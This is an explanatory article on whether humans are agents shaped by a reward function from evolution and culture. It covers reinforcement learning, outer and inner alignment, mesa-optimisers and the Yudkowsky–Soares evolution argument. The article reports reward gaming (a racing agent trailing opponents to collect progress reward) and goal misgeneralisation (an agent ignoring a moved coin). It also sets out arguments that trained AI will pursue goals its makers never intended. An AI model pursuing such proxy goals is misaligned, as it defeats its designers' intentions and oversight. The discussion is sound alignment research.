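# Humans as Agents Shaped by a Reward Function from Evolution and Culture

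## What reward, selection and alignment mean here

Describing humans as agents shaped by a reward function draws an analogy between human motivation and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In a computer, an engineer usually decides what earns the score. In humans, natural selection fills that role, and on some accounts culture does too. Some neuroscientists use the analogy to explain how brains learn. AI safety researchers also reason from humans to machines, treating people as an example of the goals a powerful learner ends up with.

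Disagreements about the analogy are partly about facts and partly about what words mean. "Reward", "goal", "fitness" and "alignment" each have more than one meaning in this literature, and an argument can look sound only because one of these words changes meaning partway through.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning problem has a learner, called an agent, and an environment. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, as (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P gives the probability of each next state, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state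 and action, not on how the agent got there.

The reward function is the rule that gives each outcome a number. The reward signal is the number delivered at a given moment, or whatever physically carries that number, such as a value in a computer's memory or, if brains have reward signals, some pattern of activity in neurons. In ordinary English, and often in psychology, a reward is an object, such as a biscuit given to a child. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, distinguish the object from the signal. They note that the signal always arises inside the learner, and that the signal produced by food depends on how full the learner is as well as on the food.

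A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. What the agent learns to increase is the return, the sum of all its future rewards after discounting:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In an example with invented numbers, a hungry person in a kitchen can eat a plain biscuit at once, for a reward of 2 and nothing afterwards, or bake a cake, which takes three steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

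| Step | State | Action | Reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ingredients on the counter | Mix the batter | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Cake in the oven | Wait | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | Cake on the table | Eat | 5 | 0.81 | 4.05 |

The return from baking is 3.05, which is more than the biscuit's 2, so baking is the better policy. If γ falls to 0.5, the cake contributes only 1.25, the return from baking drops to 0.25, and the biscuit becomes the better choice. The reward function is the same in both cases. Behaviour also depends on the agent's patience, so it does not by itself reveal what the agent finds rewarding.

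The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under its policy. Waiting by the oven earns no reward, but it has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 because cake comes next. Values are the agent's predictions of the reward it will get, and it uses them to choose what to do. Most of what people do in a day brings no obvious reward at the time, so any account of humans as reward learners depends heavily on value.

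An agent has to learn these values from experience. In Q-learning, the method that Barto and colleagues used in their experiments, the agent keeps an estimate for every action in every state. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. If all estimates start at zero and each update goes half the way, then after the first cake the estimate for eating is 2.5, the one for waiting is still 0, and the one for mixing has fallen to −0.5. The second cake raises waiting to about 1.1, while mixing falls to −0.75. Mixing starts to recover only with the third cake, because the effect of the reward for eating moves back one step per cake. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would have gone back to biscuits after its first attempt, which is why programmers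 usually make it act at random some of the time.

Barto and colleagues match the reward function to what animal psychologists call primary reward, whose effects evolution has hard-wired. They match learned values to secondary reward, which is something that predicts a primary reward and comes to work as a reward itself. An innate reward is an outcome, such as sweetness or pain, that the brain treats as good or bad because of inherited wiring. An acquired reward is an outcome that was neutral at first but that a person learned to seek for its own sake. The smell of a warm oven may be one example.

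An artificial agent's reward function nearly always comes from a person, as Mathewson (2024) stresses in *The Reward Problem*. For example, the designers of the Go-playing system AlphaGo gave it +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. For animals, theorists ultimately credit evolution, according to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025).

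### Selection, fitness and culture

Natural selection happens whenever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some inherited variants lead to more descendants than others, so that those variants become more common. The process has no foresight and no one sets a target for it, so evolution's "aim" is a figure of speech, though a hard one to avoid.

Selection also differs from reinforcement learning in what it changes. A learning agent adjusts itself after each step, based on which actions led to which results. Selection changes how common genes are in a population without changing any individual, and it depends on how many descendants an animal leaves, regardless of which actions led to them. An animal that dies young from eating a poisonous berry learns nothing from the mistake, but the next generation may contain fewer animals with a taste for that berry.

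Fitness is an organism's success in leaving descendants. Inclusive fitness measures its genetic contribution to later generations, including its effects on the reproduction of relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. Those effects are weighted by relatedness, which is one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping kin spreads when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper gives up. For example, a gene that leads a bird to give up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more would spread, because half of three is more than one.

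A question such as "why do people like sugar?" has two compatible answers. The ultimate cause is evolutionary: ancestors who liked sweet food ate more energy-rich food and left more descendants. The proximate cause is the mechanism in a living person, including taste receptors, brain circuits and memories of past desserts. It is a mistake to treat the ultimate cause as a secret motive, as if a parent comforting a crying child were really trying to spread their own genes. Curiosity shows the difference more clearly. Barto and colleagues observe that infants explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food or safety. Those benefits explain why humans are curious, but they need not be among the infant's reasons for exploring.

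Cultural transmission is the passing on of beliefs, skills, norms and tastes by imitation, teaching, approval and punishment. Unlike genes, which come only from parents, a recipe can come from a neighbour or a stranger's book and cross a continent in a year. Culture is awkward to fit into the reward analogy because it enters in more than one place. It changes the environment, for example by filling it with bakeries, and it provides rewards, such as praise for a good cake. It may also change what a person finds rewarding. *Value Internalization* (2024) grants that many desires are innate, but argues that learning must also do much to determine what people find rewarding, and that much of this learning draws on other people.

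### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment, in AI research, is the match between what a system pursues and what its designers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides the problem into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the reward function and what the designers intended. Inner alignment is the match between the goals a trained agent ends up with and the reward function that trained it.

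An example of an outer failure comes from the racing game Gran Turismo. Mathewson recounts how engineers at Sony AI trained an agent to drive in the game and at first rewarded it for progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent rather than risk a crash by overtaking, since it still collected its progress reward. This behavior did well by the reward function, but the engineers wanted the agent to win races, so they had to add a separate reward for overtaking.

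The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of an inner failure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that earned the same score in every training level. The report's terms "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" correspond roughly to outer and inner failure.

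Writers have applied these terms to people in two incompatible ways. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as the training process and the human brain as its product. In their scheme, if people do not care how common their genes are, that is a failure of inner alignment. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes instead treats the brain's innate drives, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good, as the reward function. Outer alignment then means that those drives fit the designer's intentions. Inner alignment means that the value a brain has learned to place on a plan agrees with the reward the plan would actually bring. Byrnes warns that both schemes use humans as the example but differ in the details.

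The way out is to keep two comparisons apart.

| | Selection shapes a species | Innate reward shapes one brain |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genes in a population | The connections in one brain |
| Training process | Natural selection | Within-lifetime learning |
| Score | Inclusive fitness | Innate reward |
| Product | Brains with innate rewards | Learned values |
| Time taken | Many generations | One life |
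| Sweetness example | Energy intake leads to a liking for sweetness | Sweetness leads to a love of baking, or a resolve to diet |
| Gap, when both levels are kept | Outer: fitness against innate reward | Inner: innate reward against learned values |

Innate reward appears in both columns, as the product of selection and as the score for the brain. Learned values are the goals and concerns that guide a person's choices after a lifetime of learning. A writer who drops the right-hand column has to treat the whole difference between fitness and learned values as a single inner gap, even though it involves two processes with little in common. The choice also matters for AI. Pope (2022) argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that human evolution offers very little usable evidence about how artificial general intelligence will turn out, and that individual human learning offers far more.

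The definition of outer alignment refers to a designer, but selection is not a designer. In this scheme, fitness stands in for the designer's goal by stipulation. Fitness and innate reward do differ, but calling that difference a failure requires a further argument.

### Sweetness at both levels

For most of human history, food energy was scarce, and people who got enough of it were more likely to survive and raise children. Energy intake can therefore serve as a proxy for fitness. Newborns already like sweet tastes, and ripe fruit and honey are sweet, so a person whose brain treats sweetness as good will seek out energy-rich food without knowing anything about calories.

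Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that direct rewards for survival and reproduction would arrive far too late. An animal can't learn from its own death, whereas food and warmth give feedback within minutes. Engineers face a milder version of this problem. Mathewson reports that when OpenAI's researchers rewarded an agent for the video game Dota based only on wins and losses, it trained about ten times more slowly than one that also earned points for intermediate achievements.

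Intermediate rewards are only stand-ins for fitness, and they can stop tracking it. A diet drink tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. A supermarket offers more sugar than is good for anybody, and people still like it. In both cases the innate reward works as it always did, but its link to fitness has weakened or reversed, which is the outer gap.

The inner gap develops during a person's lifetime. Suppose a child enjoys cake, then enjoys helping to make it, and thirty years later is a devoted baker who gives nearly every cake away. Sweetness helped to start the interest, but the baker now cares about the cake's texture, the craft and the neighbours. Or suppose the same child becomes an adult who decides to diet and turns down the cake. The learned value then opposes sweetness, which the brain has treated as good since birth.

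A dieter who refuses cake may still be following innate rewards. Sweetness is only one of them, and the dieter may expect others from losing weight, such as less knee pain or more admiration. The patient agent in the kitchen example also follows its reward function when it accepts −1 now to get 5 later. Refusing cake shows a gap between the dieter's values and sweetness, but not between those values and innate reward as a whole. To show that larger gap, researchers would have to add up everything the dieter's brain treats as good or bad, over years, and find that dieting brings less total reward than not dieting. No one can yet do this for a living person. The same doubt applies to the baker, since neighbours' gratitude may be innately rewarding.

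### Three claims about reward

People who say that humans are driven by reward may mean any of three things.

They may mean that a reward function shaped the person, with past reward signals strengthening some habits, tastes and ways of thinking and weakening others. This claim is about the person's history and doesn't determine what the person wants now.

They may mean that the person acts as if maximising a reward function. Taken loosely, this claim about behaviour is almost empty, because a function that gives 1 to whatever a thing does and 0 to everything else will fit anything. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, whose behaviour perfectly fits the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The claim has content only if the proposed reward function is simple enough to predict choices that no one has yet observed.

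Or they may mean that the person's ultimate goal is the reward signal itself, and that the person wants cake, friendship and the rest as ways of getting it.

A thought experiment from Hubinger and colleagues shows that one of these claims can be true without the others. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and earns 1 for reaching a door. Later it enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, and it heads for the red objects. The door reward shaped this agent, but the agent acts as if maximising a different reward, for reaching red things. Nothing in the story suggests that it wants the reward signal rather than something red.

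The same goes for the baker. Sweet tastes in childhood may well have helped lead the child to become a baker. Even if they did, that does not settle whether one scoring rule predicts when the adult will bake, rest or give the cakes away, or whether the baker would trade the kitchen for a device that produced the reward signal without any cake.

### Four views

There are four competing views of the human case. The first is that evolution trained humans for fitness but produced creatures with other desires. Hubinger and colleagues use this view as an analogy for trained AI systems. The second is that evolution in effect provided a reward function, from which each brain then learns its own values. Barto and colleagues' optimal reward framework formalizes this as a search for the reward function whose learner achieves the highest fitness. Proponents of the third view accept much of the second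 but hold that culture also shapes what people find rewarding, through teaching, praise and blame. The fourth is that people are not reward-driven agents at all, and that reward learning plays at most a modest part in human motivation.

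## The view that evolution trained humans for fitness and got other desires

AI safety researchers took this view from evolutionary psychology, where it began as one side of a dispute about animal behaviour. In the 1980s, many researchers treated animals, including humans, as striving to maximise their inclusive fitness in their current conditions. They explained a behaviour by showing how it leads to more descendants today. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued that this approach mistakes the ultimate cause of a behaviour for the organism's own goal. They wrote that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". If those programs still serve fitness, it is because present conditions happen to resemble past ones.

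One of Tooby and Cosmides's examples comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, although they would have made suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by an inherited mechanism against incest. For most of human history a child's constant companions were usually siblings, so the brain could treat early closeness as a sign of kinship and dampen attraction. In the kibbutzim, the same mechanism dampened attraction between people who weren't related, which had no reproductive benefit. A researcher determined to find a present-day benefit could still propose one, for example that strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides complain that such a researcher can always come up with another explanation of this kind.

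The two later gave the idea its standard wording, that organisms are adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximisers. To explain why a woman salts her eggs, they wrote, we should ask what taste for salt she inherited and how it suited ancestors who needed salt and had trouble finding it. They considered it a mistake to ask how she is increasing her fitness.

None of this requires a reward function. Tooby and Cosmides describe the mind as a large collection of specialised mechanisms, only some of which pursue goals.

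### Why many desires and none for fitness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, asked early on why selection that favours only fitness didn't produce creatures who want only fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that such creatures would eat because they had worked out that eating leads to descendants, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets did harm. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and then kill herself.

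Yudkowsky argues that a creature without hunger would still eat if it wanted descendants and knew that starving would prevent them, although the common answer is that it would starve. Tooby and Cosmides thought that probably no brain could hold a goal like "maximise your fitness". Yudkowsky thinks one could, given enough built-in knowledge, but that selection had no practical way to produce such a brain.

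His explanation is based on the order in which abilities evolved. Brains that learn from reward are much older than brains that plan. An animal that can't think a season ahead needs rewards that come quickly and stand in for fitness, as sweetness does. Selection accumulated many such rewards, for food, sex, status, alliances, helping siblings and finding things out.

When human ancestors became able to plan, the smallest change that made use of this ability was to direct it at the rewards they already had. Giving them a single desire for fitness would have required rewriting the whole system and including a concept that biologists only worked out in the twentieth century. Humans therefore ended up with many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

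This history is plausible, but Yudkowsky offers no fossils or brain studies to support the sequence. He does note that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, which fits the history because creatures who wanted only descendants would surely have one. He also allows that selection might produce true fitness-maximisers given another billion years.

### From one search process to another

Hubinger and colleagues turned this kind of story into a general argument about training. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A training process is an optimiser because it searches through possible versions of a system. Sometimes the system it finds is also an optimiser, in which case they call the training process the base optimiser and the system a mesa-optimiser. In their example, evolution is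 the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers because they search through plans of their own, whereas plants mostly run fixed responses that selection has tuned.

Why would a search process produce a planner instead of a set of good habits? Their answer is that habits don't stretch far in a varied world. Suppose training has P units of effort to spend, and the world contains N kinds of situation, each needing a different response. Any effort that goes into fixed responses must be divided among all N. Alternatively, training can pay a cost f(x) for a planner that contributes x units of its own in whatever situation comes up. The total effort behind each response is then:

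(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of planning uses 10 of it. With 5 kinds of situation, fixed responses alone give 200 units for each kind, while putting all of P into planning gives 100 for each. With 100 kinds, fixed responses give only 10 units for each, and planning still gives 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications, but its conclusion that variety favors planning is easy to believe. Human ancestors met far more kinds of situation than selection could have prepared them for one by one.

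A planner's training score depends on its behaviour, not directly on its objective. Suppose a lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, after a ten-second delay. If the score depends on the lamp, an agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will behave identically and earn the same score. There are usually many such stand-ins for the real objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect most successful planners to have one of them. The number of stand-ins proves little by itself, because training does not pick objectives at random.

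A better argument for this view is that stand-ins for fitness, such as avoiding pain, take less computation to pursue than fitness itself. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, a child can learn to avoid it without that calculation. Early humans could also see food and feel injuries, but they couldn't learn about DNA from experience. To want genetic success, they would have had to inherit a model of genetics along with the desire.

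The last step in the argument is that a stand-in goal can match the score in training but differ from it in other situations, as in the maze with red doors. Similarly, people use their planning ability to pursue goals that selection never favoured, and some decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues rely little on the human example. In a footnote they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. One case can show that a search process may produce a planner with aims other than the one it was selected for, but not how often that happens.

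### Soares on motives and abilities

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, relies more heavily on the human example, but he separates the claims people make with it. One is that humans do not maximise inclusive fitness and regularly trade it away for other things. Soares hopes this is uncontroversial. He expects more disagreement over the claim that an AI system which cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would create a poor future. He also believes that AI systems won't by default be nice enough to leave humanity a significant share of the universe, but he treats that as a separate matter.

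He supports the claim about humans with two thought experiments. In the first, a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that serves your fitness better. If you worry that potential mates would find you dull, the surgeon will also make you more attractive. He asks whether you would agree to this. In the second, you could die now, and something made from your atoms would then devote itself to spreading your genes. A fitness-maximiser would be delighted by both offers.

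Most people would refuse, and it is hard to see how they could then call fitness their ultimate goal. But these are tests of motive, and a creature can serve fitness quite well without caring about it. They don't measure how many descendants human desires produce, and Soares himself concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since selection would already have produced it.

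He accepts that people love their children, and asks whether they would love them less if the children had no genomes. He also accepts that evolution cannot want anything, so humans have not betrayed any wish of its. He finds no comfort in that, because a powerful AI system might regard human wishes as equally incoherent.

Soares's other main argument is that abilities generalise further than aims. Ancestral apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not reason about fitness. Their human descendants can, and they have applied their intelligence to domains far from the savanna, such as chemistry and spaceflight. But they did not come to care about fitness as their abilities grew, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

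Feedback is one possible explanation for the asymmetry. A hunter with a false belief about deer goes hungry until the belief improves, and the habits of mind that correct it also help with other problems. Only natural selection corrects a hunter for loving music, and it takes many generations.

### Sweeteners, ice cream and bear fat

Yudkowsky and Soares brought these arguments together in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Soares summarized them on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat well. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the small difference between what tasted good and what was good for them became a large one.

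In the book, they add that the outcome was unpredictable. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), one of their examples is sucralose, which satisfies the taste for sugar without supplying energy. Another example, the peacock's tail, is weaker. A heavy, conspicuous tail hinders survival but can still increase fitness by attracting mates. It may show that evolution is hard to predict, but it doesn't show an animal turning away from fitness.

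In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the general claim that knowing a mind came from selection or training tells you little about what it will want outside those conditions.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap to widen further. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, they imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They predict that parents would eventually embrace it, which would show that people value children rather than genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection acts on units of heredity, not on particular molecules. If the new machinery still passed on family traits, it's unclear that the treatment would reduce fitness.

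Ice cream is the most disputed example. Yudkowsky once said that nothing in the ancestral environment combined so much sugar, salt and fat. A reader replied that honey poured over animal fat has far more sugar and fat. An equal mixture of the two is about 41% sugar and 50% fat, whereas ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought it made the analogy more meaningful. If people prefer ice cream to something richer, and prefer it frozen to melted, their tastes are even harder to derive from what their ancestors needed.

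The book's example takes account of this. Aliens who had studied human evolution might predict that people would love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would not predict ice cream. The blogger Signore Galilei noticed that the example relies on an untested assumption, that bear fat with honey and salt is not delicious. For *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), the blogger bought a jar of rendered fat from a company in Vermont and served it to fellow writers at a blogging residency. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey. Nobody scored the snack below 7 out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both a 10. The bear fat and the ice cream each averaged 8.5.

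Yudkowsky answered that the snack is not a popular treat in supermarkets. He guessed that some of his admirers either had talked themselves into liking it because they were so set on proving him wrong, or had never much liked ice cream. Signore Galilei agreed that the sample was very biased and that the snack's novelty may have helped its ratings. The respondents were also comparing a fresh snack with their memory of ice cream.

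The two sides were partly testing different predictions. The survey is weak evidence about what people enjoy, while the supermarket is evidence about what they mass-produce, which depends on more than taste. Bears are much harder to farm than cows, so the absence of bear fat from the shops is weak evidence about its flavour. Signore Galilei still agreed with Yudkowsky that knowing people would enjoy something fatty, sweet and salty is not enough to predict which foods they will fill the shops with.

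So the aliens could have predicted the broad category but not the specific product. Whether the outcome counts as unpredictable depends on how much the details matter, and the two authors think they matter a great deal for AI.

### The argument in premises

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows. Several of its steps are in dispute.

1. Selection scored human ancestors on inclusive fitness, much as a training process scores an AI system. Critics reply that the score which trains a brain is innate reward.
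2. Selection responded only to results in ancestral conditions, so it could not favour a desire for fitness over other desires that left just as many descendants.
3. Desires for things close at hand, such as sweet food, sex and status, were easier for selection to produce than a desire for fitness.
4. As a result, humans plan in pursuit of those things and hardly ever in pursuit of fitness. Some critics doubt that goals or rewards explain most of what people do.
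5. When people gained the power to reshape their surroundings, their desires and their fitness came apart, and they followed their desires. Critics point to the size of the human population as evidence that the two have not come far apart.
6. Someone who knew only the score and the ancestral conditions could not have predicted what people would come to want, at least in the detail that matters.
7. AI training resembles selection in the respects that produced this result. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that both processes blindly adjust a system's inner parameters to get the required outward behaviour. They also acknowledge differences, which critics such as Pope consider decisive.
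8. Therefore a powerful AI system will probably want things that its makers did not intend and could not have foreseen, and the gap will grow with its power.

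## The view that evolution wrote a reward function and each brain learns from it

Defenders of this view agree with Yudkowsky and Hubinger that selection favoured fitness and that people want other things, but they disagree about what selection produced. They think it produced a learner with innate rewards, and that a person's desires come from years of learning from those rewards. On this view, no individual brain was ever trained on fitness itself. A liking for sweetness therefore does not show that selection failed, because creatures rewarded for tasting sweetness may leave more descendants than creatures rewarded for having descendants.

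That sounds paradoxical, and much of the work behind this view aims to show how it could be true. Yudkowsky attributed our many desires to the fact that brains with rewards came before brains that plan. The argument here makes the stronger claim that selection would favor rewards for food, sex and play over a wish for offspring even if it could start afresh, provided the creature is short-lived and ignorant.

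### Why a wish for offspring makes a poor reward

Hubinger and colleagues argued that fixed responses cover too few situations in a varied world and that fitness takes too much computation to pursue directly. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (2026), the economist Lionel Page reaches the same conclusions by asking how a designer would build an animal, but warns that the designer is only a metaphor for evolution.

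Even an animal that could do the calculations would have too little data to learn much, since a couple in a stable population has only two surviving children on average. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) illustrates this with a creature that reproduces without a partner and has two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the odds reversed. A creature that cares only about offspring tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and chooses at random after a tie. A does better with probability 4/9 and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the creature ends up with A only two-thirds of the time.

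A creature with an inherited taste for A always chooses A. Its line averages 5/3 offspring per generation, compared with 14/9 for the experimenters. The difference is small, but if the two lines start out equal, the one with the taste is about four times as large after twenty generations. The taste is a better guide than the creature's own experience because it reflects the results of many ancestors' lives.

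Some facts about reproduction are also very hard to build into a brain. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) mention in *Information, evolution and utility* that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and that the chance varies with the partner's age and health. Mutations can easily make sexual desire a little stronger or weaker, and selection then favours whichever strength works best, without anyone needing to know the statistic. Building in the statistic and the ability to use it would take far longer trial and error.

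Selection can't settle everything in advance, though. Robson and Robalino imagine a forager who must decide which foods to look for and where. If each food had always grown in the same place, selection could have produced a creature that went there automatically. But good spots may change within a few years, much too fast for genes to adapt, while the forager can see where the food is now. It works best if inherited tastes fix how much each food is worth and the forager learns where to find it.

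### A utility function for an agent with local knowledge

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The owner of a firm (the principal) knows less about its daily business than the manager (the agent), so the owner offers a contract that rewards the manager for good results. In the evolutionary version, selection takes the owner's place, and the contract is a utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. Economists usually assume the agent can already work out which choice has the highest expected utility, whereas a reinforcement learner has to learn this by trial and error.

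Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, gave this idea a mathematical form. In his model, individuals face gambles with unknown odds. If their utility function is based on the expected offspring from each outcome, a simple rule of thumb lets them adapt quickly to any odds, without beliefs about probabilities. Robson also showed that any rule that does best under all possible odds must behave as if it contained this utility function. Because this result is about behaviour, it could hold for a creature with nothing like a reward signal in its brain.

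Samuelson and Swinkels work out when selection would attach utility to an action as well as to its result. In their model, an individual can accept or refuse an option, such as a meal. Accepting leads to success, meaning survival for long enough to reproduce, with probability p. Refusing leads to success with probability q. The individual sees only rough signals of p and q, and turns both into estimates by the same rule, because selection can't build in a separate rule for every situation. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the act of eating is worth y. If δ is the individual's estimate of p − q, the individual eats whenever

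δ + y > 0

and the value of y that maximises fitness satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The left side of the second equation is the true average of p − q in the cases where the individual is undecided. The equation means that individuals should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good for fitness. If their own estimates already achieve this, the best y is zero, and they need to care only about success. Otherwise, a liking for eating corrects the error in these borderline cases.

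In one example, people know p, the chance that eating will succeed, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Going without food always has a 1/3 chance of success, but people's estimates of that chance are random and spread evenly from 0 to 1, so on average they are too optimistic. The best value of y, the built-in liking for food, is then 1/3. People succeed 50% of the time without this liking and about 52.5% of the time with it. If they knew the true chances for both options, they would succeed 55.6% of the time, and a liking for food could only lower that rate. Samuelson and Swinkels prove more generally that for a creature that fully understood the world, the best motive would be to care only about descendants.

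The strength of an innate reward need not match the importance of what it rewards. Courtship may need no reward of its own if people like sex and know that courtship leads to it. By contrast, people hardly ever have a reliable reason not to blink, and within seconds the urge to blink overrides whatever they think.

Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain temptation. An ancestral hunter could judge fairly well whether a trip was too dangerous, because hunting conditions changed often and visibly. The hunter's belief that food was plentiful enough to pass up a steak was less reliable, because famine could follow many good years. A large reward for eating steak would send hunters out on dangerous days, and a small one would let them pass up a steak right in front of them. A creature could get both decisions right if eating steak were moderately pleasant and leaving one uneaten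 were unpleasant. People who put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner are avoiding that unpleasantness. On this account, the inner conflict is useful and not simply a result of modern life.

The explanation is clever, but the model was built after the fact it explains was already known, and Tooby and Cosmides's complaint about researchers who can always find a benefit applies here too. The model suggests that temptation should be stronger where people's own information is worse, although Samuelson and Swinkels give several reasons why this need not always hold.

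In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker assume that happiness, the reward signal, can only rise or fall so far and that people can't tell very similar levels apart. A fixed scale would then waste much of its range on outcomes that a given person never encounters. The best scale compares each result with what the person could have expected, and it shifts as expectations shift. A pay rise therefore pleases someone for a while and then becomes normal, and a colleague's larger rise can spoil it. Robson and Robalino derive a similar return to normal from noise in neurons.

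If people foresaw that the pleasure would fade, they might not bother to pursue it. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) suggests that selection may have eased this problem by separating the utility that drives a choice from the utility a person later experiences. People would then regularly overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose, as psychologists report they do.

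All these models start with a creature that chooses by comparing utilities, so they show what selection would do with such a creature but not that humans are like this. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores useful ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary theorists, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different when these are taken into account. Tooby and Cosmides, for example, think that only some of the mind's mechanisms pursue goals.

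### The optimal reward framework

The economists' models contain little learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put it at the centre. They look for the reward function that a learner should have if the aim is for it to achieve high fitness, whatever reward it collects along the way. They define the optimal reward function for a learner A as

r* = arg max over r in R of E(world ∼ P) E(h ∼ ⟨A(r), world⟩) [F(h)]

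Here "arg max" means the choice of r that makes the rest of the expression as large as possible, and each E stands for an average. R is the set of reward functions that the learner could have, and P is the distribution of worlds in which such creatures live. For a given r, the learner spends its life in a world drawn at random from P, trying to get more reward under r. The complete history of that life is h, and F(h) is the fitness the learner achieved. The score of r is the average fitness over many such lives, and r* is the reward function with the highest score.

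The learner is never trained on F. R includes the fitness-based reward, which the learner receives whenever fitness goes up, so the best reward in R can't do worse than that one. Whether it does better depends on the learner and the environments it faces.

The formula contains two nested searches, which match the two comparisons between humans and trained agents. The outer search is for a reward function that works across many worlds, and in nature selection carries it out. The inner search is for good behaviour in one world, and the learner carries it out during its life. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture what stays the same across worlds, such as the fact that food is nourishing, and learned values to capture local facts, such as where the food is.

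### Thirst, boxes and worms

They tested this with simulated creatures on a grid of 36 squares. In each world, food was in one corner and water in another, and the creature had to learn where they were. Eating raised fitness. Drinking didn't raise it directly, but a thirsty creature couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each creature lived for 75,000 steps.

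Many of these reward functions led to more eating than the best fitness-based one, and every one that did also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04. Much larger penalties made the creatures drink so often that they did not eat enough. A creature slightly penalised for thirst therefore had higher fitness than one rewarded only for eating, even though water had no direct effect on its fitness.

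In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The creature had to open a closed box and eat at the very next step, before the food escaped. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a version in which the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. They compared 54,000 reward functions. The best one made opening a box less unpleasant than the rest of a hungry creature's experience, so the creature spent the first half of its life opening boxes and already knew how when food arrived. Creatures with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. They then mostly waited beside one box for it to close, while those that had practised ran between the two and ate more.

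In the third experiment, which had the most dramatic result, a creature lived in a small maze with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. The creature couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The creature planned its moves using what it had learned about the maze, but it wrongly assumed that it needed to know only its current position. The researchers rewarded it both for eating and for doing something it had not done recently in the same place, and varied the weight on each reward.

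| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so it moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

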